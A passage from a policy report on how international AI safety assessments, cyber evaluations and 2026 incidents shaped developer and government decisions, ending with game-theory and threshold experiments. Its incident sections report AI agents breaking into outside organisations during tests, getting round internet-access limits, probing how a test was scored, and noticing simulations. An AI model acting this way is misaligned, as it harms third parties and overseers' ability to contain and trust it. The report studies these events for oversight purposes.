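Translation caused more trouble. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent needed, which broke the tool and could make the testers' error look like a weakness in the model's Hindi or Korean. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. The humans also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's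 details to a doctor without removing the name. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and at least seven English responses showed that an agent had noticed the simulation.

With only 156 tasks and one run per language, chance alone could move a pass rate by about eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues sensibly give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact scores.

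### What made results differ

The other half of the exercise, led by Britain, dealt more directly with comparing laboratories. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. They agreed on common settings, with ten attempts at each puzzle, then each changed different settings to see which ones affected the results.

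Fewer of the test settings affected the results than the testers had expected. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and left the other's unchanged. The choice of puzzle collection had by far the largest effect. Two institutes could therefore test the same model competently and report very different success rates because one had picked harder puzzles.

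The number of attempts also affected the results. On the easier collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once would have got results that depended partly on chance. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some of these lessons will soon be out of date. The two models gained almost nothing from a budget above a million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). In later British tests, stronger models kept improving up to 100 million tokens. An institute that still used the older budget would badly underestimate these models, and its results would still match those of other institutes that made the same mistake.

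This work resembles PICES's comparison of six countries' measurements of carbon dioxide in seawater. It makes later results easier to combine, but the exercise did not name the models, so ministers learned nothing from it about any particular product. In Seoul the network completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The guide covers choosing tests, making them comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network still has nothing like the mackerel survey, in which several countries regularly measure the same thing and publish a joint estimate.

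### One simulated attack, ten attempts

The most useful public measurements so far come from institutes working alone. In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking skills. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.

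The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3.

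Ten attempts are a small sample. A model that would finish 30% of the time in the long run could easily finish once or five times in any ten. An exact 95% interval shows which long-run rates fit the count reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, its ends are the rates p that satisfy:

- lower end: P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p = 6.7%
- upper end: P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p = 65.2%

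This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally difficult.

| Model | Finished | 95% interval for the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

A single genuine success is enough to show that something is possible, so an advisory body could state with high confidence that by April 2026 at least one AI system was able to take over a small, undefended network without human help, once given access and told to attack.

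These counts give little information about how often such an attack would succeed, and they do not show that the newer version was better. If both versions had a long-run success rate of 45%, their counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, the testers would need about 40 attempts with each version. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to finish, which is separate evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos had the same score, but with intervals this wide they could still differ greatly in ability.

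More attempts would not show whether the model could break into a bank or a power company, which is the question ministers care about most, because the simulated network had no defenders and little security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute acknowledges these limits and plans to test models against defended networks.

That plan also shows that AI testers have to keep replacing their tests as models master them, whereas a fish survey is valuable partly because scientists repeat it in the same way for decades. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, the institute limits every model to 2.5 million tokens to compare new results with old ones, although this understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models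 could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February it revised this to 4.7 months. Both new models then exceeded that trend, but the tasks are too short to show by how much.

### Who lets the testers in

The British institute could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic allowed it to. The Indian Express reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. Such access mostly rests on voluntary agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

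Under these arrangements, companies get free expert testing and a chance to fix faults, and governments see models before the public does. But a developer can choose which version to provide and when. An institute that had seen only the April version of Mythos, for example, would have missed whatever changed by May, though the product's name stayed the same.

The EU has legal powers as well as voluntary agreements. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

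The AI Act also has a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a danger and ask the Commission to demand information they need from a developer. Neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel has similar powers. However, the Commission decides whether to act on the experts' request and must protect trade secrets in what it obtains. The powers also apply only to models on the EU market, which probably leaves out many that developers use only internally.

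### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms of METR's arrangement at Anthropic differ considerably from those of Apollo's at OpenAI.

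| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on risk | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
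| Publishing | No company veto; redactions in agreed categories | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms for METR. METR normally cannot access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo.

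Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That is right on the published terms, because the assessors need permission to speak to most staff and employees normally do not. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The assessors do see much that outsiders never have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

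Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas AI developers invited these evaluators and wrote or negotiated the terms. The evaluators that the two companies have announced include no government institute.

Advisory bodies benefit because conclusions based on private evidence now reach the public. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that it caused concern in the field. Bengio's writers can cite such a document but cannot check it. A similar problem arose earlier in the year, when METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied substantially on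 unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey.

METR now works inside both companies, which would make it well placed to compare them. But according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic has understandable reasons for wanting these restrictions, but they prevent the comparison between developers that an international assessment needs.

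### What rival states can share

Fisheries scientists can publish nearly everything because data such as mackerel egg counts can't be used as a weapon. But a full record of The Last Ones would show a criminal how to carry out an attack, and a successful method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards works for anyone who reads it. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, because developers may then train on them, even by accident.

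According to the British institute's account of the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as biological or hacking datasets and ways around safeguards. The published Mythos results come close to following this rule. They give the number of attempts, the token budget and the missing defences, which is everything needed for the interval calculation. Officials in Beijing could read the results as easily as officials in London, but would have found little in them to help attack a network.

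Biology is harder because the method itself can be dangerous. Testers can still publish broad comparisons. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work, and a health minister can use that finding without seeing the questions. If testers find that a model gives real help with a particular step towards a weapon, they should probably tell the developer and a few governments, and publish only that they found a serious problem. Other governments would then have to take the finding on trust.

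Rivals are the least likely to do that. The British institute is part of a government ministry and works with the country's security agencies, so a Chinese official may reasonably wonder what it leaves out. China could not repeat the April test, because Anthropic had not released the model to it.

Openly available models offer a way round this, because any government can download one and test it without permission. British and Chinese institutes could agree on a set of harmless tasks, test the same model separately and publish their results on the same day. If the results differed, both sides could look for the cause without revealing anything about their own secret systems. The AI Security Institute has already tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Joint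 tests of open models would therefore show what frontier models could do about half a year earlier, which is much more recent than the data in the last PICES status report.

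## What moved developers and governments in 2026: assessments or incidents

Two international assessments of frontier AI came out in 2026: the second International AI Safety Report on 3 February and the UN panel's first report on 1 July. That year, developers paused training and held back models, and one dropped a promise to pause. Governments opened talks and signed a voluntary accord. Their stated reasons are the best public evidence of whether the assessments influenced these decisions.

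| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given, or event it followed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Ambiguous tests, politics, and safeguards too hard for one company |
| April | Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from general release | The model's hacking skills |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The Hugging Face intrusion and a warning about a new model's hacking ability |
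| 31 August | Anthropic announces a halt to some tests and training | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress | AI that speeds up AI research, and the Hugging Face intrusion |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more training and testing | Agents had got round limits on what they could reach |
| 25 September | The US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
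| 28 September | News reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | The companies would police themselves |

None of these reasons is a finding by either panel.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The third version of the policy, from February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

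Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

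Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act together. In practice, it wrote, "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for joint action. An advisory body exists partly to make that external case. Anthropic's announcement does not cite the second International AI Safety Report, although the report had come out three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reviewed it in draft, and its headline on biological weapons describes much the same uncertainty.

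A citation would not have added much, because the International AI Safety Report based that headline finding largely on tests that Anthropic and its competitors had run or commissioned. A company that cannot interpret its own results learns little from an assessment based on them, unless the assessors also have results from other companies or from independent tests.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some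 cases.

Anthropic loosened a commitment soon after a major assessment appeared, but it remained cautious. Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests.

### A shared account in six weeks

About 1,200 OpenAI agents were running in the test that led to the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack, OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on who had done what (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The outside groups were METR, a testing group, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

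The outside groups also examined why it happened. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully might therefore not have stopped them.

Investigators could agree quickly because they were studying a single past event. An air accident investigator can establish why one aircraft crashed without estimating how many will crash next year. A panel that assesses loss of control has to make something like that estimate for systems that do not exist yet, and one event provides very little evidence for it.

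Evidence from the victim, Hugging Face, also helped. The company had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter private. Developers can keep most of their test results private.

The investigation still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Outsiders can study what agents wrote and planned only from the developer's records, and no law or treaty entitled METR or Redwood to see them. A less willing company might have published only its own account.

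The UN panel's brief on the intrusion followed on 21 September. The basic facts were public by then, so the panel could concentrate on what they meant. People who disagree about the remedy now at least refer to the same event.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) intended to prepare models for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold when it made the announcement. Axios covered the announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

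Besides the intrusion, another possible reason was a warning OpenAI had given on 7 August. It said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the highest level on its scale of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The warning was about what the model could do, and OpenAI might have issued it even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

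Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In August it also raised its rating of the risk of its models going out of control, from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

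OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a limit on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and committed to pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connects the pause with events over the summer. In both accounts, agents' actions triggered the pause.

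OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, is the clearest case in these months of a developer acting on its own tests, because no outside victim forced the decision. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model, planned for release in October, that did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. The earlier incidents may still have changed how OpenAI reacted. In May, the same test result might have led OpenAI to release the model on schedule with a warning in its documentation.

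Incidents and tests are also hard to separate because some incidents happened during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one test, and Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations during others. These events counted as incidents because they reached computers belonging to others.

### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei was worried about the pace of AI before July. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to a tree that takes a day to say hello. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he wanted governments to have the authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. By September he was arguing that the developers themselves had to slow down.

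Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had convinced him. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises them as the attack on Hugging Face and the growing ability of AI to develop better AI, which could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it. One of his two stated reasons was therefore an incident, and he presumably based much of the other on what he could see inside his own company.

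Amodei lists the main risks of AI as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Both international panels cover these risks, but for each one he links to an Anthropic publication as evidence.

He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators and that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits. Those countries' governments would then seek cooperation with authoritarian states, whose compliance would be hard to verify. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX welcomed the essay. Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

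A less flattering explanation is that Amodei's essay was marketing for the public share sale Anthropic was preparing, which Alberto lists in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as one of the ways people read it. Alberto himself takes Amodei's worries at face value and thinks the summer's hacks had made the danger real to people. If he is right, Amodei's argument was well received partly because readers had already heard about the incidents.

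Amodei returned to the subject in November with proposals for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier in general. No international scientific body appears in the five headings. Most of the evidence needed for these proposals would come from inside the companies.

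### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) nonetheless signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it falls short of a rule on the scale of take-up. It came after two months of incidents and a public appeal from the industry, which may explain why a government opposed to regulation wanted an accord.

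At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold talks (Chow, 2026). The intrusion cannot have caused that agreement, because it came two months later. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) gives a different motive, from former American officials who thought the talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable.

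China's commerce ministry said the first session was held in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

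The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and neither passage mentions a scientific assessment. The channel fits the events of the summer better than any other part of the deal. If an agent broke out of a test in one country and attacked a company in the other, the second country's government would urgently need to know that it was an accident.

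It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place, as neither government appears to have confirmed it by early December. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Three days before that, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month, and argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

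Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The main result, which Bessent reported, was an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

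The UN panel could have contributed little to this agreement, because its mandate excludes military AI. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The rival powers were willing to discuss AI risk, but they did so in private and on topics they chose themselves.

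Most of the binding rules originated before 2026. California and New York had passed laws by February, when Anthropic listed both among the governments that had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. The European Commission gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 because the AI Act had set that date two years earlier. Anthropic claims that company policies like its own helped to inform these laws. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the laws require documents much like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing voluntarily.

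### Which explanation fits best

Incidents explain the timing of the pauses in August and September better than anything else. Both developers that paused had recently discovered their own agents in other people's systems, and OpenAI paused again after a further breach. But incidents cannot explain what happened before July, including the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, the state laws and the agreement on talks with China. And Trump's stated position on regulation was much the same in November as before the incidents.

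The companies' own tests led to the Mythos decision and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and probably contributed to the August pause. Developers see these results first and in the most detail. A panel that works from published research had no information to give OpenAI about a model only OpenAI had tested.

Any argument that the assessments mattered has to be indirect. The International AI Safety Report had treated loss of control as a distinct risk since January 2025, and in February 2026 it warned that pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, ministers and journalists therefore already had a name for the problem and a report that described it as a serious risk, which may have helped them see the attack as more than an ordinary security failure.

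For developers, though, the interim report collected concerns that people in the companies already had. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, eight years before the report. Anthropic's first safety policy also predates the Bletchley summit, where the report won support. The assessments are more likely to have influenced ministers who had never read a developer's safety policy, but there is no clear example of this among the decisions of 2026.

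The five large American developers that reviewed a draft of the second report certainly received it, but the reasons they gave for the decisions of 2026 show no take-up beyond that.

However, a missing citation is weak evidence that a report had no influence. Companies write announcements for customers, investors and regulators, who rarely ask for citations. An engineer could have read the February report and argued for tighter controls in March without any public record of it. Citations can also overstate influence. In 2006, the tuna commission cited its scientists' warning and then overrode their advice.

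The dates don't show whether the UN panel's report or the attack had more effect either, because the report came out ten days before the attack and any change in August followed both.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether the assessment or the incident led to OpenAI's August controls. A spring proposal from staff that quoted the International AI Safety Report in support would suggest that the assessment contributed, while a first draft from the week after 20 July would suggest that the incident was the main cause. Investigators or courts may eventually obtain such documents.

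Outsiders can look for borrowed wording in the meantime. The two panels define loss of control differently, so a company that adopted either definition would reveal which document it had used. A systematic search of safety frameworks and system cards (the documents that developers publish with each model) would take little effort. Because all developers heard about the Hugging Face incident, researchers could also compare those that reviewed the report with those that did not. That comparison would be rough, because the two companies with the most publicised incidents were both reviewers.

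A cleaner test would require a panel to issue a serious warning before any incident had occurred. If developers then changed their practice within weeks, and their own tests had given them no reason to, the assessment would be the most likely cause. A future thematic brief from the UN panel could provide such a case, though the first one cannot because it describes an attack that had already happened.

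## What the cases share, and what is different about AI

Governments have written scientific advisers' findings into rules and then largely complied with them in only two of nine advisory arrangements, those of the ozone panels and the tuna commission's scientists.

| Advisers | Who gathers the data | Who approves the text | How often | Decision it feeds | If governments ignore it | Highest take-up |
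|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICES | Survey ships, fishing fleets | A committee with one member per country | Yearly | Catch limits | Bad publicity; mackerel lost its sustainability label | Written into a rule |
| PICES | Researchers in six countries | Governments, which can block a report | Irregularly | None in particular | Nothing | Cited |
| ICCAT's scientists (eastern bluefin) | Fleets, tuna traps, surveys | The scientific committee | Before each set of limits | Catch limits | In 2009, the threat of a trade ban | Complied with |
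| Northern cod scientists | Mostly the offshore fleet | Government and NAFO scientists | Yearly | Canada's catch limit | Nothing, until the stock collapsed | Written into a rule |
| Climate panel | Outside researchers | 195 governments, line by line | Every five to seven years | UN climate talks | Criticism and lawsuits | Written into a rule, as a shared goal |
| Ozone panels | Outside researchers, industry engineers | The panels | At least every four years | Treaty limits | A majority can outvote them; outsiders lose trade | Complied with |
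| International AI Safety Report | Others, including developers | The chair | Roughly yearly, with updates | None in particular | Nothing | Cited |
| UN panel on AI | Others, including developers | The panel | Yearly, with briefs | A dialogue that makes no rules | Nothing | Received |
| Network of AI institutes | The institutes | The institutes | Three joint tests so far | None in particular | Nothing | Received |

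The ozone and tuna advice went to meetings that had to set a limit, and gave them a rough idea of what it should be. Holding out was also expensive. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which is how it enforced its limits, according to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). The tuna fleets risked losing their main market. ICES also recommends a figure to people who must set a limit, and ministers adopt it in many cases, but a fleet that exceeds the mackerel advice can still sell its fish. No decision is waiting for advice from PICES or the AI bodies, and there is no penalty for failing to respond to it.

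Other features, such as government approval and frequent reports, seem to matter less than is often argued. The ozone panels' reports led to stricter law than the climate panel's, although governments do not approve them line by line and they appear less often than either AI body's. How closely governments follow advice also does not show how good it is, since Canadian ministers followed the cod advice most closely in the years when it was wrong.

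Nine cases are too few to prove much. If a feature belonged to two cases picked at random, there would be a 1 in 36 chance that they were the two that reached compliance. Across six such features, the chance of at least one match would be about one in six. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can easily influence whether they call a penalty heavy or light. The UN panel published its first report only in July 2026. Causation may also run the other way, because governments that already intend to act are more likely to set a deadline.

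### When shared evidence changes a choice

A simple example shows why a finding can convince everyone and still change nothing. Two states are each deciding whether to race ahead with a more powerful generation of AI systems. A state that races gains 10 units of economic or military advantage, but it also adds a probability p of an accident in which each state would lose 100 units.

- A state that looks only to itself compares its gain of 10 with its own expected loss of 100p. It stops when p exceeds 0.10.
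- The two states together lose 200p each time one of them races. They would both gain from an agreement to stop when p exceeds 0.05.

Suppose an advisory panel estimates p at 0.07 and both governments believe it. Each cell gives the result for state A and then for state B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −7, +3 |
| A races | +3, −7 | −4, −4 |

A and B are each better off by 3 if they race, whatever the other does. So both race and end up 4 worse off than if neither had. They don't dispute the science, and the governments that overfished mackerel didn't either.

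Evidence alone changes a state's behavior only if it moves the state's risk estimate across 0.10. A state that had put the risk at 0.04 and now accepts 0.12 will stop without any treaty. If it accepts 0.07, it will carry on, but it will have a new reason to negotiate. The effect can also go the wrong way. A state that had held back because it feared a risk of 0.12 would start racing once a panel convinced it that the risk was 0.07.

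The gap widens as more states join the race. With six states, each still stops on its own only when p exceeds 0.10, but the group would gain from stopping whenever p exceeds about 0.017. Fear of a rival widens the gap further. If a state would lose another 10 by falling behind, its gain from racing against an active competitor is 20, and it will not stop until p exceeds 0.20.

A penalty can close the gap, and a good assessment makes the necessary penalty smaller. At a risk of 0.07, a state will hold back if the penalty is above 3, while at 0.09 the penalty only has to be above 1. Science and enforcement therefore complement each other, as they did for tuna. Barrett and Dannenberg add a gentler method, which is to use standards that become more valuable to each country as others adopt them. They credit this method with limiting the oil that tankers release into the sea.

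### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

In the example, every act of racing adds the same risk. Some other dangers have a threshold. A fish stock, for instance, may survive heavy fishing for years and then collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what people do when they know where the threshold is and when they don't.

In an experiment at the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips in total, everyone in it lost a much larger sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

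| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150 chips, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both threshold and loss uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold sharply reduced cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others (166 chips on average when only the threshold was uncertain, against 152 with everything known) but then bought about half as many chips. Most of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of students who knew the threshold kept their pledges.

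The arithmetic of one extra chip explains the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth student's fifteenth chip saves her €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip within that range has only a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference. It is worth €0.15 to her in avoided loss plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, and a dear chip costs €1. The group as a whole gets ten times as much from it, €2, so she faces the same trap as the two states. In general, a dear chip is worth this much to its buyer:

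value in euros = 0.05 + 15 ÷ (width of the range in chips)

The value exceeds €1 only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges with ten groups each.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
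|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short when the threshold range was 145 to 155 still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapsed between that range and the next, as the formula predicts. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. If so, the new evidence comes from 300 students rather than 500.

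These students made only one decision, whereas governments meet repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play in groups of six over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they had a 42% chance, a much smaller drop than in Magdeburg.

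Two other versions of the Australian game included a warning after the fifth round. Narrowing the range to $84–156 did not help. When the warning narrowed it to $108–132, the chance of escape rose to 61%, although with ten groups per version this improvement could be luck. Two of the ten groups given the narrower range made themselves completely safe, which took $22 per player, only $2 more than the fair share of the average threshold.

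Knowing where a threshold lies is not always enough for groups to reach it, either. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a newer experiment with 750 people. It compared a threshold that cost players half their money to reach with one that cost three-quarters. All 25 groups reached the cheaper threshold when they knew where it was, but only 64% reached the expensive one. When the location of the expensive threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups reached its average value.

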